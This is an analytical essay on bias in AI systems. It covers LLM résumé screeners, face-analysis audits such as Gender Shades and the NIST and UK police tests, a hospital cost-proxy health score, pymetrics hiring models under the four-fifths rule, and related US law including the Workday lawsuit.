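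A third possibility is that the models are doing what economists call statistical discrimination, which means using group membership to infer qualities that a résumé doesn't show. For example, an employer who believes that Black applicants face more obstacles might conclude that a Black applicant with good grades is more able than a white applicant with the same grades. Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern in post-trained models, which gave Black, female and disabled candidates more credit for the same skills but penalized them more heavily when a résumé listed no work experience. A blanket preference for these groups would not produce the heavier penalty.

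This reading explains details that the other two don't, but the researchers inferred it from patterns in the models' choices. The same patterns could result from training text that praises successful members of minorities, even if the models infer nothing about ability. Wang and colleagues also leave open whether any such inferences would be accurate.

For race, the evidence supports a limited form of the overcorrection reading. Post-training probably causes most of the present gap in favor of Black candidates, but nobody has shown that the gap began as a correction of the opposite bias in these models. "Discrimination in favor of Black-named candidates" describes the result without assuming a cause. A developer could test the cause directly by post-training two copies of the same pre-trained model, one with the examples about equality and one without, and having both screen the same résumés.

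## Face analysis systems with unequal error rates

Face analysis systems can be biased by making more mistakes about some groups than about others, even when they don't favor anyone the way biased résumé screeners do. In 2017, commercial software misidentified the sex of up to a third of darker-skinned women in photographs, but under 1 percent of lighter-skinned men. Government tests have since found that software for recognizing individuals also has large gaps in error rates between groups. The closest human counterpart is the other-race effect, people's tendency to recognize faces of their own group better than those of other groups.

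### Parliamentarians' photographs

In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) audited three products that label a face as male or female. They first examined two existing collections of test photographs and found that 80 percent of the people in one and 86 percent in the other had lighter skin. Darker-skinned women made up only 4.4 percent of the first collection, so a product could do badly on their faces and still score well overall.

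Buolamwini and Gebru built a new collection from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, all countries with many women in parliament. A dermatologist rated each person's skin on the Fitzpatrick scale, which doctors use to judge the risk of skin cancer. It runs from type I, the palest, to type VI, the darkest, and is coarse for darker skin, since three of its six types can apply to people seen as white. Buolamwini and Gebru counted types I to III as lighter and IV to VI as darker. They labeled each person's sex from their name, title (such as "Ms") and appearance.

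In April and May 2017 they ran the portraits through products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. The table gives the percentage of each group that the products misclassified.

| Group | Share of portraits (%) | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darker women | 21.3 | 20.8 | 34.5 | 34.7 |
| Darker men | 25.0 | 6.0 | 0.7 | 12.0 |
| Lighter women | 23.3 | 1.7 | 6.0 | 7.1 |
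| Lighter men | 30.3 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| All women | 44.6 | 10.7 | 21.3 | 20.3 |
| All darker people | 46.4 | 12.9 | 16.5 | 22.4 |
| Everyone | 100 | 6.3 | 10.0 | 12.1 |

An overall error rate is an average weighted by the size of each group. For Microsoft, it is

0.213 × 20.8 + 0.250 × 6.0 + 0.233 × 1.7 + 0.303 × 0.0 ≈ 6.3

Splitting the results by sex alone gives an error rate of 10.7 percent for women, which combines the 20.8 percent for darker women with the 1.7 percent for lighter women. Splitting them by skin type alone gives 12.9 percent for darker people, which combines darker women with darker men. Both figures are far below the rate for darker women. For Face++, a reader could also wrongly conclude from the skin-type average that the product did worse on darker men than on lighter men, when it did equally well on both.

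An auditor also could not have worked out the error rate for darker women by adding the skin-tone gap to the gender gap. Microsoft's error rate was 6.0 percentage points higher for darker men than for lighter men, and 1.7 points higher for lighter women than for lighter men. If these effects added up, its product would have misclassified 7.7 percent of darker women. The same sum for Face++ gives 5.9 percent, about a sixth of its actual error rate for darker women.

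Raji and Buolamwini repeated the audit in 2018, after the companies had released new versions of their systems, and published the results in *Actionable Auditing* (2019). The error rate for darker women had fallen to 1.5 percent for Microsoft, 4.1 percent for Face++ and 17.0 percent for IBM.

### Three tasks and two kinds of error

Guessing someone's sex is a different task from recognizing who they are. A gender classifier assigns a single picture to a category. Recognition software turns each picture into a vector and compares two vectors to get a similarity score. Verification compares two pictures to check a claimed identity, as when a phone unlocks for its owner. Identification compares one picture with a database and returns the closest candidates. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, complain that people often cite studies of gender classifiers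 as evidence against face recognition, which those studies did not test.

Face recognition software makes a false match when it links pictures of two different people, and a false non-match when it fails to link two pictures of the same person. Both errors depend on the threshold, the similarity score at which the software declares a match. Raising the threshold reduces false matches but increases false non-matches. Most systems use the same threshold for everyone, so if pictures of different people tend to get higher similarity scores in one group than in another, the first group will have more false matches.

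False matches and false non-matches harm different people. A phone's owner can usually fix a false non-match by trying again, but a false match unlocks the phone for a stranger. In a police search, a false match can bring an innocent person under suspicion, while a false non-match helps an offender escape. False matches can also harm shoppers. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* cites Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain whose surveillance system produced thousands of false matches, according to the Federal Trade Commission.

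### The American tests

NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, tests algorithms that developers submit. For their 2019 study, Grother and colleagues ran 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people through 189 algorithms. False match rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while false non-match rates usually differed by a factor of less than 3.

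In good-quality photographs from immigration applications, false matches were most common among people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and least common among Eastern Europeans. In American police mugshots, they were most common among American Indians. With most algorithms, women had two to five times as many false matches as men. False non-matches followed a different pattern, and in the mugshots Black people had the fewest. Reporting only one kind of error could therefore reverse the conclusion about which group the software served worst.

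One group's error rate can also be many times another's while both are low. The Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* reports that, excluding Somalia, nearly all comparisons between countries gave false match rates below 1 percent. That is a fair point about verification, which makes one comparison, but a search makes many. If an algorithm wrongly matched one pair of strangers in 100,000, comparing a face with 19 million photographs would produce about 190 false matches. Some search algorithms do more than repeat one-to-one comparisons, so this calculation doesn't apply to all of them.

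NIST's newer examples, updated in December 2025, come from searches of a database of about 350,000 people. They include a false match rate about 200 times higher for East Asian women than for European women, and one about 19 times higher for West African women. In another example, no group's rate was more than three times that of Eastern European women.

NIST warns that these ratios depend on who is in the database, because a larger group gives the software more chances to find a lookalike. The database contained 94,115 East Asian women, 27,994 Eastern European women and 10,675 West African women. If the chance of a false match rises in proportion to the size of a person's own group, equal group sizes would reduce the East Asian ratio from 200 to about 60 and raise the West African ratio from 19 to about 50.

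The best algorithms do much better. In 2019, Grother and colleagues detected no group differences in false matches for several search algorithms, including one from IDEMIA. IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced in August that it ranked in the top tier for fairness on this error in NIST's latest results.

### The British police tests

British police use a search algorithm made by Cognitec to compare pictures of unknown people with photographs taken in custody. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) reports about 19 million images in the database and about 25,000 searches a month. To test the algorithm for the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), researchers reused photographs from a 2022 test of another algorithm. The photographs showed 401 volunteers, mostly from acting and extras agencies. The researchers searched for these people among about 180,000 custody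 photographs, with about 30,000 of each sex in each of three ethnic groups.

When the volunteer had a photograph in the database and the researchers set no threshold, the algorithm ranked the right person first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches. The gaps appeared once the researchers set a threshold. The first two columns below give the percentage of searches that produced a false match when the person was not in the database. The last column gives the percentage of searches that missed the person when they were in the database.

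| Group | False match, threshold 0.7 | False match, threshold 0.8 | Missed, threshold 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 71.6 | 9.9 | 9.9 |
| Black men | 26.8 | 0.4 | 17.0 |
| Asian women | 48.0 | 3.0 | 3.1 |
| Asian men | 38.6 | 5.3 | 1.0 |
| White women | 14.9 | 0.1 | 7.9 |
| White men | 8.4 | 0.0 | 9.5 |

At a threshold of 0.8, the false match rate for Black people as a whole was 5.5 percent, but nearly all of these errors involved women, so the average understates the worst result, as it did in the 2017 audit. At 0.9 there were no false matches for anyone, and the highest error rate was for missed matches among Black men.

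The size of the gap also depends on the threshold, so a ratio quoted without its threshold is incomplete. Black people had about 4 times the false match rate of white people at a threshold of 0.7, about 10 times at 0.75 and more than 100 times at 0.8. The last ratio is very uncertain because white people had almost no false matches at 0.8.

These false matches directly harm the people whose custody photographs come up by mistake, not the person police are looking for. The National Physical Laboratory estimated the demographic makeup of these people, assuming that the faces police search for have the same makeup as arrests. At a threshold of 0.7, Black women would be 9 percent of the wrong top candidates, although they account for about 1 percent of arrests. The real share is probably lower, because the test database contained as many Black women as white men and the police database presumably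 does not.

The Home Office says that a trained operator and an investigating officer check every possible match, and that it has bought a new algorithm that police can use at settings with no significant differences between groups. But Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* reports that the bias had been known for over a year, and that forces had successfully lobbied to use the system after complaining that a more accurate version gave them fewer potential suspects. Police might object to a stricter setting because, by the laboratory's figures, raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 removed the remaining false matches but also cut correct matches from 99.0 to 91.9 percent.

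Live systems, which compare passers-by with a watchlist, have done better. Science & Technology in Policing's *Fairness and Accuracy of Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition Algorithm* summarizes a 2026 test of a Corsight system. The test found no statistically significant differences between groups at two of the three main thresholds, but this does not prove there were none. In the Cognitec test, at a threshold of 0.85, Black women had a false match rate of 1.2 percent and white people had no false matches, yet the laboratory judged the variation too small to be statistically significant.

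### The other-race effect

Psychologists have known for decades that people recognize faces of their own racial group more accurately. In a 2001 review covering nearly 5,000 participants, Christian Meissner and John Brigham found that people were 1.56 times as likely to mistake a new face for a familiar one when the person was of another race. They found no direct link between the strength of this effect and people's racial attitudes. Experience seems to matter more. In a 2005 study, Sandy Sangrigoli and colleagues found that Korean adults adopted as children by European families recognized white faces better than Asian ones.

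P. Jonathon Phillips and colleagues looked for the same pattern in software in *An Other-Race Effect for Face Recognition Algorithms* (2011). They combined eight algorithms from Western countries into one and five from East Asian countries into another. At the strict thresholds that most security systems need, the Western combination was more accurate on white faces and the East Asian one on East Asian faces.

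They then compared both combinations with people, using a measure that covered all thresholds. This time both combinations did better on white faces, which were the majority in the database, but the advantage was much larger for the Western combination. The human participants showed the usual other-race effect, but their accuracy varied less with the race of the faces than the software's did. Grother and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2019. A number of algorithms developed in China had low false match rates for East Asian faces, sometimes lower than for white faces.

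The analogy therefore holds in that both people and algorithms are probably best at telling apart the kinds of face they have learned from, and neither needs to dislike anyone to have this bias. But an algorithm has no race of its own, and its developer's country is only a rough guide to the faces in its training data. The analogy also does not explain why women have more false matches than men across algorithms and datasets, or why children and old people have more than middle-aged people.

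*Gender Shades* is even weaker evidence of a machine version of the other-race effect. Buolamwini and Gebru included Face++ partly to see whether a Chinese product would do better on Asian faces, but their test photos came from six parliaments, none of them in Asia. The audit also tested whether software could tell women from men, whereas the human effect is about telling individuals apart.

Grother and colleagues cite evidence that a reviewer's own demographic group affects how well they judge faces from other groups. This matters when police check a list of candidates, because a white officer may be worse than a Black officer at noticing that the search returned a Black woman by mistake. The National Physical Laboratory did not test the officers, so its figures don't measure how many false matches they would catch.

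### Skin, lighting, face shape or training data

Buolamwini and Gebru could not see the companies' training data, and skin type in their sample largely matched region. About 570 of the 589 darker-skinned parliamentarians came from Africa, and about 590 of the 681 lighter-skinned ones came from the Nordic countries. The two groups may also have differed in face shape, hairstyle and how they were photographed.

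South Africa offered a partial check on whether differences between countries' photographs caused the gap, because its parliament had members with a wide range of skin types and consistent, high-quality portraits. Microsoft's product misclassified 23.8 percent of the darker-skinned women there and nobody else, so those differences are unlikely to explain the whole gap. Lighting could still matter, because default camera settings often suit lighter skin and may underexpose a darker face photographed in the same room. Also, only about 27 of the South Africans were lighter-skinned women, too few to conclude much from an error rate of zero.

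To separate the causes of unequal error rates, researchers need to change one feature at a time. They can alter the skin tone in a picture without changing the rest of the face, crop out the hair, or photograph the same people in different lighting. To test the effect of training data, they have to train the same software several times on different mixtures of faces.

Vidya Muthukumar and colleagues tried some of these changes in *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images* (2018). Neither skin tone nor hair length explained the poor results for darker women. Their analysis pointed instead to differences in lip, eye and cheek structure, and they found that the software treated makeup as a strong sign of a female face. In *Towards Causal Benchmarking of Bias in Face Analysis Algorithms* (2020), Guha Balakrishnan and colleagues generated artificial faces that differed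 in chosen features. They found effects of gender, hair length, age and facial hair, although an ordinary comparison of photographs had suggested a bias by skin color.

The two studies reached different conclusions about hair, perhaps because they tested different software and changed the pictures in different ways. Both found that skin color was probably not the main cause of errors in gender classification, but that may not be true of face recognition. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* explains that false non-matches depend strongly on image quality, which suffers when dark skin is poorly lit. False matches occur even in excellent pictures, mainly because faces are anatomically similar. Having too few training pictures from a group can also make the software worse at telling members of that group apart.

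### "Racial and gender bias" as a name

The 2017 findings became publicly known as racial and gender bias, but the audit measured skin type and used binary labels for sex. Buolamwini and Gebru chose skin type because racial categories vary between countries and over time, and people in one category can have very different skin types. Their paper's subtitle, "Intersectional Accuracy Disparities in Commercial Gender Classification", describes the result more precisely.

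"Racial bias" is still a defensible name for the outcome, since most of the darker women were African and most of the people the software worked well for were not. But it is misleading as an explanation if readers take it to mean that the software reacted to skin color or had a low opinion of Black women. *Fuck the Algorithm* (Stinson, 2022) describes the findings in terms of Black women and white men, and reports that people attribute the gap to a lack of Black and female faces in the training data. That explanation is plausible, but the collections that Buolamwini and Gebru found to be unbalanced were test collections.

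NIST prefers "demographic differential" to "bias", because "bias" has different meanings in statistics, sociology and engineering. The term is precise but means little to the public. Supporters of the technology have also argued over moral labels. The Security Industry Association (2020) cites a think-tank reply to the 2019 tests whose title calls the best algorithms "Neither Racist Nor Sexist". A near-zero gap in error rates is good evidence that an algorithm treats groups alike, but a large gap would not show that it was prejudiced. "Unequal error rates" is a better name, as long as the writer also states the kind of error, the groups and the threshold.

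### The Obama photograph

In June 2020, a picture on Twitter started a dispute about whether data alone cause such biases. A program that sharpens faces had turned a blurry but recognizable photograph of Barack Obama into a picture of a white man with blue eyes. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, replied that "ML systems are biased when data is biased". He said that the program had learned from mostly white faces, and that the same program trained on pictures from Senegal would make everyone look African.

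Timnit Gebru, a co-author of *Gender Shades* who co-led Google's AI ethics team at the time, objected: "You can't just reduce harms caused by ML to dataset bias." She was talking about harms in general, while LeCun was explaining one program's output, so they were partly arguing about different questions.

LeCun was probably right that different training pictures would have changed the face the program produced for Obama. But the designers' choices also affected the result, because many sharp faces can produce the same blurry picture. The designers decided how the program would choose among those faces and that it would return a single confident answer. Stinson lists problem selection, algorithm design, model building and use as other places where bias can enter.

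The British police tests are a clearer example than the Obama picture, because the algorithm and its training data stayed the same. At a threshold of 0.8, Black women had by far the most false matches. At 0.9 there were no false matches, but the software missed 13 percent of Black people, compared with 9 percent of white people and 2 percent of Asian people. The training data may explain why similarity scores differed between groups, but whoever set the threshold determined which kind of error people faced.

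## Two scoring systems that never saw race

An AI system can leave a racial group worse off without processing a name, a face or anything written about race. Researchers found this in two systems that didn't have race as an input. American hospitals used one, a health score, to choose patients for extra care, and employers used the other to screen job applicants by how they played computer games. Both results became known as racial bias, but the racial gaps arose in different ways, and only the health score's gap has a known cause.

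### A health score that predicted cost

Many American health systems offer extra help, such as a dedicated nurse and more appointments, to patients with complicated illnesses. Places are limited, so hospitals use software to estimate who needs the help most. Ziad Obermeyer, Brian Powers, Christine Vogeli and Sendhil Mullainathan studied a widely used commercial product of this kind in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (*Science*, 2019). They analyzed the records of about 6,000 Black and 43,500 white patients at one teaching hospital.

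The product used insurance data, such as past diagnoses, treatments and costs, to predict how much each patient's care would cost over the next year. Its developer had left race out. Patients whose scores were in the top 3 percent automatically qualified for the program.

The system used cost as a stand-in for need. People with more complex needs generally cost more to treat, as *Ethical Issues of Digital Twins for Personalized Health Care Service* explains, but spending also depends on whether a person can get care. In the hospital's records, Black patients cost about $1,800 less a year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Suppose a white patient and a Black patient each have five chronic illnesses, but the white patient's care costs $12,000 a year and the Black patient's costs $10,200. An accurate prediction of cost would give the white patient a higher score,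 and the Black patient would have to be sicker to get the same one.

Obermeyer and colleagues found that, at the cutoff for automatic enrollment, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses, about 26 percent more than the average of 3.8 among white patients.

The score predicted costs well. Black and white patients with the same score went on to have about the same costs. In Fazelpour and Danks's terms, it had little statistical bias as a measure of cost but a lot as a measure of health. The lower spending on Black patients could have several causes. Poverty makes it hard to reach a doctor even with insurance, and some doctors may treat Black patients differently or fail to earn their trust. Only some of these causes involve prejudice, but the score would be the same whether or not prejudice lowered the spending.

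To estimate how many people the gap affected, the researchers replaced the healthiest white patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients from below it until no such swaps were possible. The share of Black patients above the cutoff rose from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. The researchers chose the swaps using patients' actual illnesses, which a hospital can't fully know in advance. They made no new prediction, although *Ethical Issues of Digital Twins* presents the rise as the effect of replacing the proxy.

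In a second exercise, the researchers did replace the target. They trained new models on the same data and changed only what the models predicted. Black patients made up 14.1 percent of the top-scoring group when the target was total cost, and 26.7 percent when it was the number of active chronic illnesses. The choice of target must have caused the difference. The 26.7 percent figure is also a more realistic guide than 46.5 percent to what a hospital could achieve with a better target.

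*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* stresses that these findings come from a single algorithm at one academic medical center. The exact figures may well differ elsewhere, but the developer found the same kind of gap in its own data on about 3.7 million patients. The developer and the researchers then tried predicting a mixture of health and cost, which reduced the health gap between Black and white patients with equal scores by 84 percent.

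### Games instead of résumés

The hiring system came from pymetrics, a company that sold screening software to large employers. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analyzed the company's records from December 2018 to December 2022. These cover 4,197,168 applications from 3,372,132 people for 1,746 positions at 156 employers. Pymetrics supplied the data but could not veto the research.

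Applicants played 12 or 16 online games designed to measure traits such as risk-taking, processing speed, trust and planning. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 people who already did the job from random profiles in its database, based on how they played. The model then gave each applicant a score between 0 and 1, and recommended those who scored above 0.5.

On average, 41.8 percent of applications got no recommendation. Employers made the final decisions, but the average position attracted 2,404 applications, so a recruiter was unlikely to look at those without a recommendation.

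If an employer has rarely hired Black people, its current employees are a skewed sample of the people who can do the job, and a model trained on them could learn to prefer any style of play that is less common among Black applicants. The model would then repeat the employer's past choices, as the St George's program did, but without using surnames. Pymetrics tried to prevent this by removing bias from each model before use. In a study that pymetrics funded, outside researchers inspected seven models and confirmed that training constrained them to avoid adverse impact.

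### The four-fifths rule

Adverse impact is a substantially lower selection rate for one group than for the most selected group. US regulators have long measured it with the impact ratio, which divides the first rate by the second. Under the four-fifths rule, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign.

Across all positions together, pymetrics recommended 52.5 percent of applications from Black people and 58.3 percent of those from white people, who had the highest rate. The calculation is

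impact ratio = 52.5 / 58.3 ≈ 0.90

This ratio is above 0.8, so the system passes. The ratios for Asian and Hispanic applicants are higher still. Researchers at pymetrics reached the same conclusion in an earlier analysis.

Bommasani and colleagues also required a gap to be statistically significant before they counted it as adverse impact. For selection rates s₁ and s₂ in groups of n₁ and n₂ applications, with p as the selection rate of both groups combined, the test statistic is

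z = (s₁ − s₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

A z-score beyond 1.96 in either direction is statistically significant. The pooled data, with roughly 155,000 applications from Black people and 638,000 from white people, give a z-score of about 41, so chance can't explain the gap. The system passed only because the gap was smaller than the rule's threshold.

### Testing each position separately

Bommasani and colleagues argue that pooling misuses the rule, because regulators designed it to examine one employer's selection for a particular job. They imagine a vendor that recommends only men as doctors and only women as nurses, but whose pooled rates for men and women could be identical.

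When each position was tested separately, 10.62 percent of those with enough data showed adverse impact against Black applicants. These positions received 39,986 applications from Black people, or 25.87 percent of all applications from Black people, and 30.70 percent of Black applicants applied to at least one of them. If Black applicants to these positions had been recommended at the same rate as the group with the highest rate, another 11,513 applications would have received a recommendation. Adverse impact against Asian applicants appeared in 5.32 percent of positions, which received 14.74 percent of all applications from Asian people.

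The share of applications affected is more than twice the share of positions affected, partly because of how the test works. The test is more likely to flag positions with many applicants, since a gap is easier to confirm in a larger group.

Pooling can hide a gap in two ways. The simpler one is that gaps in opposite directions cancel out, as in this invented example.

| Position | White applicants recommended | Black applicants recommended | Black rate / white rate |
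|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst | 50 of 100 | 35 of 100 | 0.70 |
| Clerk | 50 of 100 | 55 of 100 | 1.10 |
| Both together | 100 of 200 | 90 of 200 | 0.90 |

The analyst position fails the four-fifths rule, and its gap is statistically significant. The pooled ratio of 0.90 passes, but the small advantage the clerk model gives Black applicants does not help those who apply to be analysts.

Pooling can also hide gaps that all run in the same direction. Suppose 80 percent of white applicants and 60 percent of Black applicants are recommended for one position, and 40 and 30 percent for another. Both positions have a ratio of 0.75 and fail. If white applicants split evenly between the two positions, their overall rate is 60 percent. If four-fifths of Black applicants choose the position with the higher rates, their overall rate is 54 percent, and the pooled ratio is again 0.90.

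The published figures don't show how much each effect contributed. Averaged over positions, the impact ratio for Black applicants was 0.84, lower than the pooled 0.90 but still a pass. Part of that drop occurs because the pooled test compares Black applicants with white applicants, while each position's test uses whichever group did best in that position. White applicants were not always that group, and their average ratio was 0.96.

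Adverse impact against Black applicants also varied by occupation, appearing in 16.7 percent of the computing and mathematics positions but only 3.1 percent of the sales positions. Few positions had adverse impact by sex alone. But 43.84 percent of Black women's applications went to positions with adverse impact against Black women, compared with the combination of race and sex with the highest selection rate.

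### Chance and missing answers

Bommasani and colleagues tested 772 positions for adverse impact against Black applicants. In 136 of them, the gap was both statistically significant and large enough to fail the four-fifths rule. If no model had a real gap, chance would still produce a significant result against Black applicants in about 2.5 percent of the tests, or 19 positions, and some of those gaps would be too small to fail the rule.

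They then applied the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which ranks the results from least to most likely to be luck and sets a stricter standard when there are more tests. It is meant to keep false alarms to about 5 percent of the results that remain. The correction reduced the count from 136 positions to 82, which is the 10.62 percent. The uncorrected count may still matter to regulators, who can investigate one employer at a time.

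The correction does not address another source of false alarms. Each position's best-performing group serves as the standard, and sometimes that group was merely lucky, which makes every other group look worse. The results for Hispanic applicants suggest this was a small problem. They were nearly as numerous as Black applicants and faced the same kind of comparison, but only 6 of 748 positions showed adverse impact against them after the correction.

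Missing data are a bigger weakness, because about 60 percent of applicants had no recorded race. Pymetrics asked for race on a screen at the end, and only if the employer allowed the question. Bommasani and colleagues tested only positions with at least 30 applicants who reported their race, so 974 of the 1,746 positions have no result for Black applicants.

They expect that the missing data led them to undercount adverse impact, because some affected applicants didn't report their race and some affected positions had too few answers to test. This is probably true of the totals, but the 10.62 percent figure could be too high or too low. Positions with few answers may differ from the rest, and people who reported their race may differ from those who didn't. For example, if Black applicants who did well in the games were less likely to report their race than white applicants who did well, the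 recorded gap would be larger than the real one.

The data are also international. Only 16 percent of applicants reported living in the United States, more than half gave no country, and the most common city was London. The four-fifths rule is a reasonable yardstick for such data, but US employment law would not apply to many of these jobs.

### One vendor at many employers

An applicant who meets discrimination at one firm can try another, but that helps less when many firms use the same vendor. Pymetrics reused an applicant's game results for 330 days, and 42 of its models screened applicants for more than one employer. If one of these models rejected an applicant at one company, it would automatically reject them at another that used it.

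Among people who applied to four positions, 10 percent received no recommendation. If each position had independently rejected 41.8 percent of applicants, the figure would be about 3 percent. Among the 522 people who applied to exactly ten positions, 4 percent received none, but that is only about 21 people. Bommasani and colleagues made a more careful comparison using each position's actual rejection rate and confirmed that repeated rejection was more common than independent decisions would produce.

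They take this as evidence that relying on one vendor makes outcomes more uniform. For contrast, they reanalyzed the fictitious applications from Kline, Rose and Walters's experiment, where the results at different employers were close to independent. The comparison is weaker than it looks because Kline, Rose and Walters designed their résumés to be equally appealing, whereas real applicants differ in ability. A weak candidate may be rejected everywhere, even by employers with nothing in common. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that they had no measure of applicant quality.

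In their simulation, pymetrics ran 939 randomly chosen applicants through 495 models, and even the least successful applicant got 52 recommendations. That is somewhat reassuring, but people don't apply for every kind of job. When the researchers limited the simulation to models that screened similar applicants, people needed 25 applications to get the risk of being rejected every time below 0.1 percent, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent. The people these models repeatedly reject don't necessarily share a race or sex, so discrimination law may not protect them.

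### What "racial bias" leaves out

A paired test, which found the bias at St George's and in language models that screen résumés, would not have worked on either system. An auditor can't change a person's race and run the software again if the software receives neither race nor a name that suggests it. A white patient with the same insurance records as a Black patient would have got the same health score. Only an outcome audit could find these gaps, and the audits of the two systems measured different things.

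Obermeyer and colleagues compared patients who had the same score and found that the Black patients were sicker. An audit of selection rates would have missed this. Black patients made up about 12 percent of the sample but 17.7 percent of those above the cutoff, so they were roughly one and a half times as likely as white patients to qualify. Under the four-fifths rule, the score would have shown no bias against Black patients and would even have appeared biased against white patients. But Black patients were so much sicker on average that they should have qualified even more often.

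Bommasani and colleagues had only selection rates. They did not know how well any applicant would have done the job, or whether the games predicted job performance. They therefore could not tell whether a lower rate for Black applicants reflected a skewed choice of example employees, unequal familiarity with this kind of game, or a difference in some trait that matters for the job.

It is also unknown why pymetrics's attempt to remove bias fell short. A plausible explanation is that applicants differed from the people in the training data, so the model treated groups alike in training but not in use.

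The term "racial bias" therefore accurately identifies who loses out. Black patients missed out on care that equally sick white patients received, and Black applicants got fewer recommendations at many positions. The term is useful because a hospital that hears only of "an error in the target variable" may not realize which patients it is failing. Bommasani and colleagues mostly write "adverse impact", but some of their tables use "biased" as shorthand for models that fail the test.

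"Racial bias" is a poor guide to what went wrong. The developers had already left race out of the inputs, but the term may lead readers to think that the software detected patients' race or that removing race would fix the problem. The health score needed a different target. The hiring models need testing position by position, and possibly different games or example employees. "Cost-for-need bias" better describes the health score's fault, and "adverse impact against Black applicants" describes what is known about pymetrics. Neither system had anything resembling an attitude to Black people, although prejudice in medicine or past hiring may have affected the data.

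### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

American employment law already separates a decision's effect on a group from the employer's reason for making it. Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of race or another protected characteristic, and it generally requires proof of intent. Disparate impact means using a neutral rule that burdens one group without adequate justification, whatever the employer intended. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 is the main federal law on both. The Supreme Court recognized disparate impact under Title VII in 1971, and Congress added it to the statute in 1991.

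If changing the name on a résumé changes the answer, that looks like disparate treatment, at least in its effect. The pymetrics results fit disparate impact. Title VII covers only employment, so the hospital score would fall under other laws, but it is also a neutral rule with unequal effects.

A failed four-fifths test doesn't prove a violation. Knappenberger (2026) explains in *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional* that a worker traditionally had to show that a specific practice caused a significant disparity. The employer could reply that the practice served a legitimate business purpose, but the worker could still win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative existed. Bommasani and colleagues have evidence about the disparity but not about the business purpose or the alternatives.

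The federal government has turned against this form of liability. President Trump challenged it in a 2025 executive order, and on June 9, 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the guidelines of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, are unconstitutional. The office objected that the guidelines punish unequal effects regardless of intent and pressure employers to make decisions based on race. Under its reading, the law forbids only practices that suggest "a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination", and aptitude tests are presumed to be job-related unless they are irrational or arbitrary.

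The concern about pressure has some basis, because a vendor that adjusts its models until every racial group passes at a similar rate is using race in their design, even if the finished models never process it. But the office's reading would leave little room to challenge systems like pymetrics's, since a company that tries to remove bias is unlikely to appear to intend discrimination, even when the attempt fails. Civil rights advocates fear that the opinion will make discrimination harder to prove (Hill, 2026, *DOJ Deems EEOC Protection Against Worker Discrimination Is Unconstitutional*).

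The opinion guides federal agencies but does not bind courts or repeal the statute, so workers can still sue. The EEOC has moved in the same direction, sending the White House a proposal to withdraw decades-old guidelines on avoiding inadvertent discrimination in hiring, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. These are presumably the 1978 guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule.

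In July 2026 the commission also voted 2 to 1 to propose ending the yearly reports in which larger employers count their workers by race and sex. Greene (2026), in *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers*, reports that the commission considers the data unnecessary for enforcing the law. The reports could not have revealed the pymetrics gaps, because they count employees rather than rejected applicants, but without them it would be harder to notice which employers deserve a closer look.

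### New York City's audit law

New York City's Local Law 144, passed in 2021, requires employers that use automated hiring tools to obtain an independent bias audit each year and publish the impact ratios. It sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a bad result and keep using the tool. The law can still help applicants and journalists find problems if the published ratios are informative.

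The city's audits may not reveal adverse impact in individual positions. Bommasani and colleagues point out that the city lets a vendor supply an auditor with data from several employers, and that its sample calculation appears to combine all of it. An audit of pymetrics done this way would publish a ratio of about 0.90 for Black applicants and would not show the 82 positions with adverse impact. Researchers have also found that the law's effect is limited because employers have considerable discretion to decide that it doesn't cover them.

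*AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports that violations can cost up to $1,500 a day. By contrast, a Connecticut law that took effect on October 1, 2026, requires no particular ratio or audit result for this purpose, but it bars employers from using AI as a defense against discrimination claims.

### The Workday case

*Mobley v. Workday* is the most prominent American test of who is legally responsible for such software. Workday makes business software, including tools for screening job applicants, and says that more than 11,500 organizations use its products. Derek Mobley sued the company in 2023, alleging that its algorithm discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled, according to WSB-TV's *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings* (2026).

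Several attempts to narrow the case have failed. In May 2025 the court provisionally allowed applicants to join an age discrimination claim together, and more than 15,000 have done so. *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026) reports that the judge refused to dismiss further claims in June 2026. These rulings let the claims proceed but did not decide whether Workday's software discriminated.

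The plaintiffs now want to represent nationwide classes of applicants who allege discrimination by race, sex, age or disability. On November 10, 2026, Workday asked the court to reject these classes and break up the existing age group. In two filings, summarized in Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), the company argues that employers, not Workday, decide whom to reject, and that there is no evidence its AI features ever scored most of the 15,000 people. Two companies built the three disputed features using different data, and each customer chooses whether to switch them on and how to configure them.

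Workday also argues that the plaintiffs report similar outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and nearly 500 that had not. The similarity is weak evidence that the features made no difference, because people who join such a lawsuit have mostly been turned down and would report mostly rejections whatever the software did. A useful comparison would need the selection rates for all applicants to both groups of employers.

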